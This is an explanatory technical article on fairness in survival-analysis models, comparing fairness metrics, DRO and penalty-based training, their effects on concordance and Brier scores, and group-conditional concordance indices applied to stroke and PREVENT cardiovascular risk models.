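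A model passes this test more easily in a small group. Suppose its predictions for a group are all close to 50% and all five percentage points too high. With 200 people in the group, the test statistic is about 2, far below the usual cut-off of about 15.5. With 2,000 people it is about 20, and the model fails. A minority group is often the smaller one, so a model may pass there with an error that would make it fail in the majority.

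An inaccurate model can also count as fair if its errors are similar in all groups. For example, a model that overestimates everyone's survival by the same amount would count as fairly calibrated.

Analysts can turn any score for survival models into a group metric by calculating it for each group and comparing the results. In *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*, Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022) studied how well existing scores work for this purpose. They introduced bias into data sets, for example by removing some members of a disadvantaged group, and checked whether the scores detected it.

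### Training for the worst-off subpopulation

Group-based penalties require someone to name the groups first. Hu and Chen avoid this with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which aims for a low average loss in every subpopulation above a minimum size. The developer sets this minimum as a share α of the population. With α = 0.1, the method covers any subpopulation of at least 10% of people, whether or not anyone has identified it as a group.

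Nobody could check every possible subpopulation, but a result from optimisation theory makes this unnecessary. The developer minimises

K · √( (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, Lᵢ − η)² ) + η, where K = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1)

Lᵢ is person i's loss and η is a threshold. People whose loss is below η contribute nothing to the sum, and squaring gives the most weight to those furthest above it. Training repeats three steps:

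1. Calculate each person's loss with the current model.
2. Keep the model fixed and find the η that minimises the formula.
3. Keep η fixed and adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce the formula.

Suppose 100 patients have three different levels of loss and α is 0.5. The best threshold is then 1.29, and the patients influence the next adjustment as follows:

| Loss | Patients | Share of influence, ordinary training | Share of influence, DRO |
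|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 25 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 15 | 15% | 59% |

The formula's value is 2.59. It is always at least as high as the average loss of any subpopulation of the chosen size, so reducing it limits how high that average can be. Here the worst-off half of the patients have an average loss of 1.94. With α = 0.1, the threshold rises to 3 and only the 15 patients with the highest loss affect the result.

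A high loss does not always mean a model treats someone unfairly. A healthy patient who dies in an accident has a high loss under any sensible model. DRO also gives such patients more influence, because it uses only the size of the loss.

#### Why the Cox loss needs special treatment

The theory behind DRO assumes that each person's loss depends only on that person's data. The usual Cox loss breaks this assumption. For someone who had the event, it is

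Lᵢ = log( Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ)) ) − f(xᵢ), with the sum running over everyone still under observation at person i's event time

For patient C, the sum covers C, D and E. If the model raises E's risk score, C's loss rises, although nothing about C has changed.

To address this, Hu and Chen split the training data at random into two halves. They calculate the loss of each person in the first half by comparing that person only with people in the second half. If we treat the second half as fixed, each loss depends on one person, so the theory applies. They then swap the halves and average the two results, so everyone's loss is used.

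The drawback of the split is that each person is compared with only about half as many others. Hu and Chen prove that, under certain conditions, the split loss approaches its expected value as the sample size n grows, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. But they know of no clear way to measure how far this expected value is from the original Cox loss.

They also tried two alternatives. The first applies DRO to the usual Cox loss despite the problem, which worked well in their experiments but has no theory to support it. The second estimates the baseline hazard and the risk scores together, using a longer form of the Cox loss in which each term depends on one person. Each term in SODEN's loss already depends on one person, so SODEN needs no splitting. DeepHit needs splitting only because part of its loss compares pairs of people.

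Another problem with the usual Cox loss is that it is 0 for everyone who is censored. In one of Hu and Chen's data sets, 72.5% of people are censored, so at most 27.5% can have a loss above 0. A group with more censoring will tend to have a lower average loss, even if the model predicts no better for it, and DRO may then give that group too little weight. The longer form of the loss avoids this because it gives censored people a loss too.

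*Fair Federated Survival Analysis* (Rahman and Purushotham, 2025) adapts DRO to settings where several institutions train a shared model without pooling their records.

### Which criteria conflict?

The metrics fall into three kinds, according to what a low score requires:

| Metric | What a low score requires | Use of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| F_I | similar predictions for similar people | none |
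| F_G and F_∩ | similar average predictions across groups | none |
| F_CI | similar predictions for similar people | only to choose pairs |
| F_CG | similar predictions for similar people in the same group | only to choose pairs |
| Concordance imparity | similar ranking accuracy across groups | compares predictions with outcomes |
| Fair calibration | accurate probabilities, or similar errors, in each group | compares predictions with outcomes |

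DRO is a training method and not a metric, but its aim is closest to similar accuracy.

Similar average predictions conflict with calibration whenever event rates differ. Suppose two groups of equal size have true five-year survival rates of 80% and 50%. If a model is calibrated in each group, its average prediction must be 80% in one and 50% in the other. If its average predictions are equal, at least one of them must be wrong:

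| Predictions | F_G at five years | F_CG | Average error in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for group 1, 50% for group 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 65% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 15 points |

More data or better training cannot remove this conflict. The conflict is exact when F_G uses survival probabilities and looser when it uses relative hazards, because two groups can have the same average relative hazard and still differ somewhat in average survival.

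F_CG does not conflict with calibration in this example because it does not compare the two groups. Predicting 65% for everyone also gives a concordance imparity of 0 if no two events happen at the same time, since every pair has tied predictions and both groups score 0.5. A model that ignores everyone's features can therefore get a perfect score on every metric in the table except fair calibration, so developers add fairness penalties to a loss instead of minimising the penalties alone.

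Similar ranking accuracy across groups can also conflict with calibration, even without a difference in event rates. If risk varies widely in one group and little in another, the true probabilities themselves will rank members of the first group more accurately. A developer who wants equal concordance fractions may then have to worsen the predictions for that group.

Choosing between these criteria requires a view about why the groups differ. Equal predictions make little sense for old and young patients, but they are easier to defend if the recorded outcomes reflect unfair treatment, as when police arrest people of one race more often for the same behaviour. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) points out that statistical definitions of fairness cannot distinguish between such causes, even with unlimited data. It proposes dividing a difference in survival between groups into parts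 with different causes and tracking how each part changes over time, which requires assumptions about what causes what.

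## What happens to the two scores when a model is trained to be fair?

A model that gives everyone the same survival curve passes most tests of fairness, but it can't help a hospital decide whom to treat first. Its C-td is 0.5, and its integrated Brier score (IBS) can be no better than that of the Kaplan–Meier forecast. Researchers therefore report accuracy scores alongside fairness metrics to show how much accuracy a fair model has lost. They need one score for the ranking and one for the probabilities, because training for fairness can leave the ranking almost unchanged while making the probabilities much less accurate.

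### Three data sets and a 5% rule

Hu and Chen compared ordinary and fair versions of Cox models, DeepHit and SODEN on three public data sets:

| Data set | People | Censored | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLC (residents of a US county aged 50 or over) | 7,874 | 72.5% | age, gender |
| SUPPORT (severely ill hospital patients) | 9,105 | 31.9% | age, race, gender |
| SEER (breast cancer patients) | 28,018 | 65.4% | age, race |

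They set aside a random fifth of each data set for testing. They then trained each model ten times, holding out a different fifth of the remaining data each time to choose the model's settings, and averaged the ten test results.

The main settings are the weight λ of a fairness penalty and, for DRO, the minimum subpopulation size α. Hu and Chen chose them using a rule from Keya and colleagues. Among the settings that lowered concordance by no more than 5% on the held-out data, they took the one with the best fairness score. They did this once with concordance imparity as the fairness score and once with F_CG. The rule doesn't use the IBS, so a setting can be chosen however inaccurate the model's predicted probabilities are.

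A 5% loss in C-td can remove a large part of a model's advantage over chance. On SUPPORT, the ordinary Cox model has a C-td of 0.6025, only 0.1025 better than chance. The rule allows a fair model to lose 0.030, or 29% of that margin. On FLC, where the Cox model scores 0.8032, the same rule allows a loss of 13% of the margin.

These four comparisons show how different the results can be:

| Data set and attribute | Fairness score in the rule | Model | C-td | IBS | Concordance imparity | F_CG |
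|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC, age | concordance imparity | Cox | 0.8032 | 0.1739 | 0.535% | 0.0044 |
| | | DRO-Cox | 0.7959 | 0.1408 | 0.051% | 0.0012 |
| FLC, age | F_CG | DeepSurv | 0.8070 | 0.1767 | 0.294% | 0.0050 |
| | | DeepSurv with Keya's group penalty | 0.8061 | 0.4713 | 0.270% | 0.0014 |
| SUPPORT, gender | either | DeepSurv | 0.6108 | 0.2417 | 1.622% | 0.0046 |
| | | Deep DRO-Cox with split data | 0.5772 | 0.6387 | 1.553% | 0 |
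| SEER, race | F_CG | DeepHit | 0.7156 | 0.1715 | 3.282% | 0.0099 |
| | | DRO-DeepHit | 0.6951 | 0.4122 | 3.252% | 0.0002 |

In the first comparison, DRO-Cox reduces concordance imparity to a tenth of its value in the ordinary model, while C-td falls by less than 1% and IBS improves by 19%. But the gap was small to begin with, since the ordinary model's ranking accuracy differed between the two age groups by only about half a percentage point.

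In the other three comparisons, C-td falls by 0.1%, 5.5% and 2.9%, while the IBS rises to between 2.4 and 2.7 times its former value. All three fair models have an IBS far worse than 0.25, the score for predicting 0.5 for everyone at every date. Their F_CG scores are much better than those of the ordinary models, so a reader who saw only C-td and F_CG would consider all three a success. Concordance imparity, however, has hardly changed.

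The IBS for Keya's group penalty also varied widely across the ten trained models, with a standard deviation of 0.2142, compared with 0.0020 for C-td. The models therefore ranked people almost equally well but gave them very different probabilities.

The choice of fairness score can matter as much as the choice of model. On FLC, Hu and Chen's deep DRO-Cox has a concordance imparity of 0.073% when the rule uses concordance imparity and 2.43% when it uses F_CG. The higher figure is eight times that of the ordinary DeepSurv model, although F_CG falls almost to 0. Hu and Chen saw a similar pattern with DeepHit. They conclude that a low concordance imparity may go with a low F_CG, but that the reverse may not hold.

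Their main tables contain 48 fair versions of the two Cox models with settings chosen by concordance imparity. Of these, 44 have a lower C-td than the ordinary version, but 38 have a better IBS. Of the ten with a worse IBS, seven are worse by at least 0.02 and three by less than 0.002. So fairness training usually reduced these models' ranking accuracy, while their predicted probabilities mostly got better and occasionally got much worse.

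Hu and Chen also plotted C-td against F_CI and F_CG for different values of α, and concluded that DRO-DeepHit did best. DRO-DeepHit's IBS of 0.4122 is the highest (worst) in their main tables for SEER. They say the DRO versions of DeepHit are slightly less accurate than the original, which fits the C-td but not the IBS.

### Keeping the order while shrinking the differences

Shrinking all of a Cox model's risk scores by the same factor moves everyone's predicted survival closer to the population average, which can make the model look fairer without changing its C-index.

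Suppose three patients have risk scores of −1, 0 and 1, and about 70% of patients like them survive to some date. If we re-estimate the baseline hazard after each change, the predictions are:

| Risk scores multiplied by | Predicted survival of the three patients | Expected Brier score if row 1 is true | Expected Brier score if row 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 75%, 45% | 0.176 | 0.237 |
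| 0.1 | 72%, 70%, 67% | 0.203 | 0.210 |
| 0.01 | 70.2%, 70.0%, 69.7% | 0.209 | 0.210 |

The C-index is the same in all three rows. Shrinking the predicted differences between patients makes the Brier score worse if the patients really differ as much as in the first row, and better if the original model exaggerated their differences.

This seems to have happened in Hu and Chen's experiments, although they don't offer it as an explanation. When they chose settings by F_CG on FLC, DRO-Cox scored exactly 0 on F_CI and F_CG, so the pairs that these metrics compare had almost the same predicted survival. Its C-td was still 0.7958, against 0.8032 for the ordinary Cox model.

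The penalty that Zhao and Ng tested, which pulls each person's prediction towards those of similar people, had a very strong effect of this kind. In the ordinary neural Cox model on FLC, the risk scores of similar people differed by 6.26 on average, which makes one person's hazard more than 500 times the other's. The strongest penalty they tried cut the average difference to 0.013, or about 1% in the hazard. The average difference also fell by more than 98% on two small data sets, of 481 patients and 432 released prisoners.

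Zhao and Ng plotted the C-index and the IBS for a range of penalty weights and found that the results for survival models depended on the data set, especially for the two small ones. They did not propose the strongest penalty as the best choice.

### When the probabilities are wrong for everyone

Shrinking predictions toward the average cannot alone explain an IBS of 0.64. If everyone's prediction moves to the true population average, the Brier score can't exceed 0.25. A higher score means many people received confident predictions that were wrong.

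We can estimate the size of the error by comparing two models on SUPPORT. The linear DRO-Cox model made nearly identical predictions for everyone and had an IBS of 0.221, so a forecast that gives everyone the correct average probably scores about the same. The split deep DRO-Cox model also made nearly identical predictions for everyone but scored 0.639. The difference, 0.418, is the average squared error in its predictions of average survival. The square root is about 0.65, so those predictions were typically wrong by about 65 percentage points.

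The model may have predicted almost certain survival for everyone. Its IBS would then equal the share of people who had died by each date, averaged over all the dates. That could be 0.64 on SUPPORT, where more than two thirds of the patients died during the study. On FLC, where just over a quarter died, the same model had an IBS of only 0.165. The same mistake would look much less serious there because most people survived.

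DRO can also cause such errors directly, because it gives most influence to people with high losses. Suppose a study follows 100 patients for a year, records no features, and 10 of them die. If the loss is the squared error, the correct prediction of 90% survival gives each survivor a loss of 0.01 and each patient who died a loss of 0.81. To reduce the larger loss, DRO with an α of 0.3 or less lowers the predicted survival to 50%, where everyone has a loss of 0.25. This raises the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.25.

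DeepHit's loss can push predictions further. Suppose the model divides the year into ten intervals, with one death in each, and adds an eleventh for everything later. If we leave out the part of the loss that compares pairs of patients, DRO stops when all eleven intervals have the same probability. The model then predicts that only 9% of patients survive the year, although 90% do, and its Brier score at the end of the year is 0.74.

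This would fit Hu and Chen's results for DRO-DeepHit with settings chosen by F_CG. The IBS rose from 0.215 to 0.249 on SUPPORT, where most patients died. It rose more on the two datasets where most people were censored, from 0.156 to 0.275 on FLC and from 0.172 to 0.412 on SEER.

The usual Cox loss avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the overall level of risk, which the analyst estimates afterwards from everyone's data. Hu and Chen's version of DRO that trains the baseline hazard together with the risk scores lacks this protection. With linear risk scores, its IBS was worse than the ordinary Cox model's on all three data sets (0.392, 0.312 and 0.242). With a neural network, it was worse only on SUPPORT, so this explanation doesn't account for every result.

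#### A federated example

FairFSA is Rahman and Purushotham's version of DRO for hospitals with separate records. Its loss is close to a squared error. For each person and date, it compares predicted survival with a *pseudo-value*, a number that stands in for the person's status and allows for censoring. Hospitals whose models have a higher C-index get more weight in the shared model.

They simulated five hospitals and compared FairFSA with several other methods, including FedPseudo, which uses pseudo-values without DRO:

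| Data set | FedPseudo, C-index | FairFSA, C-index | FedPseudo, IBS | FairFSA, IBS | FedPseudo, average unfairness | FairFSA, average unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.077 | 0.001 |
| FLC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| SEER | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.036 | 0.000 |

FairFSA's IBS is close to 0.25 on all three data sets, while the federated Cox model's ranges from 0.07 to 0.20. We would expect this if DRO had pushed everyone's predicted survival towards 50%, as in the example with squared errors. On FLC, both models have a C-index of 0.79, but the Cox model's IBS is only 0.07.

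Rahman and Purushotham conclude that FairFSA balances fairness and accuracy, based on the C-index and on errors in predicted event times. On FLC, FairFSA's average error for people who died was 2,139, against 9,275 for the federated Cox model. But that measure leaves out everyone who was still alive, so a model that predicts deaths too early can do well on it. They plan to study calibration to improve the IBS.

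### Why does the integrated Brier score sometimes improve?

Adding a fairness penalty improved the predicted probabilities in most of Hu and Chen's Cox models, even though the penalty makes a model fit its training data less well. This is probably because the models without the penalty had poor probabilities to begin with.

When F_CG is used to choose the settings, two of the DRO models on FLC, one linear and one neural, have IBS values of 0.1330 and 0.1331. Three DRO models on SEER score 0.1868 or 0.1869. All five have F_CI and F_CG scores of 0 or almost 0. Different models are unlikely to agree this closely unless they predict nearly the same survival curve for everyone, so a simple forecast that ignores the features would probably get the same scores.

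If so, the ordinary Cox model, with an IBS of 0.1739 on FLC and 0.2128 on SEER, was worse than that simple forecast on both data sets. A penalty could then improve the IBS just by making the predictions more alike. The features contain useful information about survival probabilities, since an ordinary SODEN model had an IBS of 0.1550 on SEER.

Keya and colleagues were surprised to find the same kind of improvement in 2020. They tested their penalties on FLC and on COMPAS, a data set of 10,314 offenders, about 27% of whom reoffended:

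| Data set and model | C-index, test data | Brier score, training data | Brier score, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, ordinary Cox | 0.665 | 0.153 | 0.188 |
| COMPAS, individual penalty | 0.634 | 0.165 | 0.182 |
| COMPAS, group penalty | 0.658 | 0.161 | 0.181 |
| COMPAS, intersectional penalty | 0.645 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| FLC, ordinary Cox | 0.803 | 0.130 | 0.224 |
| FLC, individual penalty | 0.790 | 0.172 | 0.191 |
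| FLC, group penalty | 0.777 | 0.161 | 0.195 |
| FLC, intersectional penalty | 0.789 | 0.156 | 0.198 |

Every penalty made the Brier score worse on the training data and better on the test data. Keya and colleagues attribute this to less *overfitting*, which is when a model learns accidental patterns in its training data that don't hold for new people. A penalty limits how closely the model can follow such patterns.

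That may be part of the answer for COMPAS, but it is less convincing for FLC. The ordinary FLC model is linear, has six features and was trained on about 5,000 people, so it has little room to overfit. Its C-index was also higher on the test data (0.803) than on the training data (0.794). A problem with the baseline hazard would be a better explanation, because it would make the predicted probabilities less accurate without changing the ranking.

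Other researchers have tested DRO with a neural Cox model on the FLC data and found that it made the probabilities worse:

| Researchers | Concordance, ordinary | Concordance, DRO | Brier score, ordinary | Brier score, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Chen | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.177 | 0.160 |
| Do and colleagues | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| Rahman and Purushotham | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

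The Brier scores cover different ranges of dates, so only the changes within each row are comparable. DRO improved the score in the one study where the ordinary model seems to have been worse than a simple forecast. An improvement in the IBS may therefore be due more to a poor ordinary model than to the fairness method.

### Removing group information from predicted times

*Fair Survival Time Prediction via Mutual Information Minimization* takes a different approach to both the penalty and the rule. Do and colleagues call their method FAST. Its penalty is the *mutual information* between a person's group and predicted survival time, which is 0 if the predicted time reveals nothing about the group:

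loss = −log-likelihood + γ · I(A, T)

Here A is the sensitive attribute, T is the predicted time and γ is the weight of the penalty. No simple formula gives the mutual information, so a second neural network estimates it during training. The method repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random event time for each person from the model's predicted survival curve.
2. Pair each time with the person's real group, and also with a group taken at random from the data.
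3. Adjust the second network so that it gets better at telling the real pairs from the random ones. The better it can do this, the higher the estimated mutual information.
4. Adjust the survival model so that it fits the data while making the second network's task harder.

The event times in step 1 come from the whole predicted curve, so the baseline hazard affects this penalty, though it does not affect the penalties of Keya and colleagues.

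Do and colleagues also allowed a 5% loss of accuracy, but they applied the limit to the Brier score. Among the settings within that limit, they chose the one with the most equal Brier scores across groups. They tested FAST on FLC, on SUPPORT and on data from the Framingham Heart Study. For neural Cox models, the changes from the ordinary model were:

| Data set | Method | Difference between groups' average predictions | Brier score | C-index |
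|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC, sex | FAST | −70.8% | +1.2% | −0.4% |
| | Keya's group penalty | −51.3% | +13.9% | −2.9% |
| | DRO | −50.7% | +13.6% | −2.9% |
| Framingham, sex | FAST | −3.6% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| | Keya's group penalty | −25.4% | +36.5% | −9.1% |
| | DRO | −50.1% | +14.1% | −15.7% |
| SUPPORT, race | FAST | −22.8% | +1.0% | −0.3% |
| | Keya's group penalty | −29.3% | +38.6% | −7.4% |
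| | DRO | −26.5% | +37.8% | −7.4% |

On FLC, FAST made the groups' predictions more similar than either of the other two methods, and it lost much less predictive performance. On Framingham, it lost almost no performance but barely made the groups' predictions more similar. The other two methods exceeded the 5% limit on all three data sets, so presumably none of the settings that Do and colleagues tried for them stayed within it.

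Do and colleagues suggest that the older methods did badly because they ignore the baseline hazard. In support, they point out that Rahman and Purushotham's 2022 penalties, which use survival probabilities instead of relative hazards, raised the Brier score by no more than 1.5%.

Calibration sometimes became much worse even though the Brier score barely changed. Applying FAST to DNNSurv, another neural survival model, on FLC improved the Brier score by 0.9% but raised the average calibration error from 3.6 to 8.8 percentage points. With DeepHit, the Brier score worsened by 5.4% and the calibration error rose from 5.8 to 13.8 points. Part of the discrepancy may come from censoring, because the paper's calibration error uses Kaplan–Meier estimates, which account for censoring, while its Brier score doesn't correct for it.

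They also tested what happens when one group has a shorter follow-up. In the FLC training data, they cut the maximum follow-up for men from 15 years to as little as 7, which censored more of the men. The ordinary models' calibration got worse and their Brier scores became less equal between men and women, but their concordance changed relatively little. FAST reduced the gap in Brier scores at every length of follow-up and kept the overall score within the limit.

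### A forest that improved on both scores

Zhang and Weiss found that fairness training improved both kinds of accuracy. They compared an ordinary random survival forest with their own fair version. The arrows show the change from the ordinary forest to the fair one:

| Data set and disadvantaged group | C-index, disadvantaged group | C-index, other group | C-index, everyone | Brier score, everyone |
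|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT, women | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.166 → 0.132 |
| ROSSI (released prisoners), African Americans | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.151 → 0.127 |
| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.156 → 0.138 |
| KKBox (music subscribers), women | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.142 → 0.131 |

The disadvantaged group gained far more than the other group lost. On COMPAS, the ordinary forest ranked African Americans only slightly better than chance, so a better model could improve their score a lot. When an ordinary model performs this poorly for one group, making it fairer need not make it less accurate.

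But other studies have found smaller gaps. Zhang and Weiss report that an ordinary Cox model on SUPPORT has a C-index of 0.741 and a concordance imparity of 17.45% between men and women. Hu and Chen report a C-td of 0.603 and a concordance imparity of 1.43% for an ordinary Cox model with the same attribute and number of features. The C-index and C-td should be nearly identical for a Cox model, so the researchers must have prepared or evaluated the data differently. If Hu and Chen's figure is typical, an ordinary Cox model has little imparity between men and women to correct in these data.

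Zhang and Weiss also tested Keya's penalties and got less favourable results than Keya and colleagues did. The individual and group penalties made the Brier score worse in seven of eight comparisons. On COMPAS, the individual penalty raised it from 0.204 to 0.250, whereas in Keya and colleagues' tests it fell from 0.188 to 0.182.

### How much does fairness cost?

The studies agree much better on the cost in ranking than on the cost in probabilities. These are the changes from an ordinary model to a fair one:

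| Researchers and models | Limit on lost accuracy | Change in concordance | Change in Brier score or IBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keya and colleagues, three penalties | 5% of C-index | −4.6% to −1.1% | −15% to −3% |
| Hu and Chen, 48 Cox models | 5% of C-td | −7.9% to +0.2% | −27% to +164% |
| Do and colleagues, FAST | 5% of Brier score | −2.7% to +0.5% | −1% to +5% |
| Rahman and Purushotham, FairFSA against FedPseudo | no fixed limit | about −3% to 0% | about +25% to +240% |
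| Zhang and Weiss, fair forest | none | +0.1% to +5.3% | −20% to −8% |

Most of the fair models lost at most a few percent of their concordance. The main exceptions were the older methods that Do and colleagues tested, which lost up to 16%. Hu and Chen's models sometimes lost more than 5% because their 5% limit applies to the held-out data, and results on the test data can differ.

Training for fairness made the predicted probabilities more accurate in some studies and less accurate in others, partly because the limits on lost accuracy applied to different scores. Hu and Chen limited the loss of C-td and got a wide range of IBS values, including some worse than those of a model that predicts 0.5 for everyone. Do and colleagues limited the loss in the Brier score, and FAST stayed within that limit or very close to it. FairFSA had no fixed limit, but its developers stopped training at the best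 C-index and gave more weight to hospitals with a higher C-index. It kept its C-index but lost much of the accuracy of its probabilities.

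## Do equal scores across groups show that a model is fair?

The C-index and the Brier score are averages over everyone in the test data, so a large group affects them more than a small one. Suppose 900 people belong to a majority and 100 to a minority, and a developer replaces one model with another:

| | Brier score, majority | Brier score, minority | Brier score, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
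| New model | 0.140 | 0.250 | 0.151 |

The overall score improves, although the new model does no better for the minority than a model that predicts 50% for everyone.

Small groups count for even less in the C-index because it compares pairs. If the minority is 10% of the sample and both groups have similar event times, 81% of comparable pairs contain two majority members, 18% contain one person from each group, and 1% contain two minority members. A model that ranks 80% of every kind of pair correctly has a C-index of 0.80. If it ordered the minority-only pairs at random instead, its C-index would still be 0.797.

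*KAISEN* (2026), which examines how well audits of clinical risk models work, points out that such gaps can arise even in a model that doesn't use a sensitive attribute, because health records contain indirect signs of a patient's income, neighbourhood and access to care. Most evaluations still report overall scores and add group scores only inconsistently.

Calculating each score by group would show the minority's loss in the first example. But a model can have equal group scores and still treat groups unfairly, and group scores can differ even when all of a model's predictions are correct.

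### Two perfect scores and an unfair order

Suppose we follow six people until they all die. The members of group 1 die in years 1, 3 and 5, and the members of group 2 die in years 2, 4 and 6. A model ranks the members of each group correctly but gives everyone in group 2 a higher risk score than anyone in group 1.

| Who dies first | Who dies later | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 3 | 3 |
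| Group 2 | Group 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 3 | 3 |

Each group has a C-index of 1 when we score it separately. Yet a hospital with three treatment places would give all three to group 2, including one to the person who lives until year 6, while the person who dies in year 1 would not get one.

The C-index for all six people is 9/15, or 0.6. This is low enough to suggest a problem, but it doesn't show which group the model harms. Concordance imparity doesn't detect the problem. It compares each member of a group with everyone else, so a pair within the group counts twice. The model gets 9 out of 15 comparisons right for each group, so the difference between the groups is 0.

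### The group-conditional concordance index

The index xCI, from *Towards Fair Predictions*, treats the four rows of the table as four separate scores. For groups a and b, it is

xCI(a,b) = P( M(xᵢ) > M(xⱼ) | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, i is in a, j is in b )

The first index in xCI is the group whose member has the event first. In the example, xCI(1,1), xCI(2,2) and xCI(2,1) are all 1, and xCI(1,2) is 0.

The ordinary C-index is a weighted average of these values. Every comparable pair belongs to exactly one row of the table, so we can add up the correctly ranked pairs row by row and divide by the total:

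C = Σ w(a,b) · xCI(a,b), where w(a,b) is the share of comparable pairs in that row

For the six people, this is 3/15 × 1 + 3/15 × 1 + 6/15 × 0 + 3/15 × 1 = 9/15.

The weights depend on who has events first, not on the model's predictions. If one group usually lives longer, there are few pairs in which its member dies first, so mistakes in those pairs hardly change the C-index. Suppose two groups of equal size have hazards of 0.1 and 0.3 per year. A member of the first group dies before a member of the second in only 12.5% of all pairs. If a model ranked just 30% of those pairs correctly, but 95% of the reverse pairs and 75% of the pairs within each group, its C-index would still be 0.77.

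Researchers had already separated such pairs for yes-or-no outcomes. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares the texts in one subgroup with all other texts and scores the two directions separately. Kallus and Zhou introduced a similar measure for risk scores that year. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes the overall area under the ROC curve (AUC) as a weighted sum of within-group and cross-group values.

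### Stroke, heart disease and cross-group pairs

*Towards Fair Predictions* applies xCI to models of ten-year stroke risk, trained on combined data from three American studies of heart disease: the Framingham Offspring study, MESA and ARIC. The third model in the table is an accelerated failure time model, in which each feature stretches or shrinks the time until the event.

| Model | Both Black | Both white | Black patient has the stroke first | White patient has the stroke first |
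|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 |
| Random survival forest | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.829 | 0.602 |
| Accelerated failure time | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.746 | 0.570 |

When the groups are scored separately, their scores differ by at most 0.04, in favour of white patients. The cross-group scores differ by 0.18 to 0.23, in favour of Black patients. If a clinic used one of these models to choose between a Black patient and a white patient for preventive care, it would choose correctly much less often when the white patient was going to have a stroke first.

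The second case study tests the PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed to predict cardiovascular disease. They calculate risk separately for men and women and don't use race. The test data included about 20,000 patients and came from Truveta, a platform that holds patient records from health systems across the United States.

| Event | Both men | Both women | Man has the event first | Woman has the event first |
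|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |
| Disease caused by clogged arteries | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.700 |
| Heart failure | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.823 |

The equations rank women more accurately than men when we score each sex separately. In pairs of one woman and one man, however, they are more accurate when the man has the event first. *Towards Fair Predictions* infers that women could miss out on preventive care if a clinic used the equations to allocate it, although it doesn't consider the cross-group differences substantial.

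The same numbers can also be read more favourably. For any cardiovascular disease, when the person who stayed healthy longer was a man, the equations ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly if the person with the earlier event was also a man and 75.5% if that person was a woman. When the person who stayed healthy longer was a woman, the figures were 81.5% and 82.5%. So the equations identified women with early events about as well as men with early events when both were compared with men who stayed healthy longer, or both with women who did. The cross-group difference arises because healthy women are easier than healthy men to tell apart from people who have an event.

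The stroke models fail this check. When the person who stayed healthy longer was white, the Cox model ranked 83.5% of pairs correctly if the patient who had the earlier stroke was Black and 75.4% if that patient was white. The difference was similar when the person who stayed healthy longer was Black (71.8% against 62.2%). Among patients who have strokes, the model therefore tends to give Black patients higher scores than white patients.

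#### Does it help to leave out the sensitive attribute?

Another experiment used the FLC data, in which the event is death. A Cox model that included sex ranked far more mixed pairs correctly when the man died first than when the woman did. This difference almost disappeared in a model that left out sex, and the accuracy within each sex barely changed.

| Cox model | Man dies first | Woman dies first |
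|---|---|---|
| With sex | 0.805 | 0.426 |
| Without sex | 0.641 | 0.628 |
| With sex, altered data | 0.805 | 0.426 |
| Without sex, altered data | 0.775 | 0.465 |

To create the altered data, the experimenters raised one blood measurement by 1 and lowered another by 1 for every woman. The blood measurements then partly indicated each person's sex, so leaving sex out of the model no longer made much difference. The model that included sex was unaffected because it could undo the change.

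In the original data, the model with sex ranks more mixed pairs correctly than the model without it only if the man dies first in more than 55% of them. Otherwise, leaving out sex would not reduce accuracy.

### One number per group

Four groups have 16 xCIs, which are hard to take in at once. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (August 2026), Wang, Hong and colleagues proposed summarizing them with one number per group, the group-level concordance index (gCI). A group's gCI is the share of pairs ranked correctly among all comparable pairs that include at least one member of the group.

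They also tested it on the PREVENT equation for disease caused by clogged arteries, using a larger set of Truveta records. The cohort had 554,675 people, 1.8% of whom had an event, and the test set had 166,088 people. They also calculated gAUC, a version based on the AUC, which ignores event times and compares people who had an event with people who didn't.

| Patients | C-index within the group | gCI | AUC within the group | gAUC |
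|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |

Patients with private insurance had a within-group C-index of 0.787 and a gCI of 0.816. The gap between private and public insurance grew from 0.104 to 0.186 when the score included cross-group pairs. The three racial groups had almost identical within-group C-indices, but their gCIs ranged from 0.765 to 0.840.

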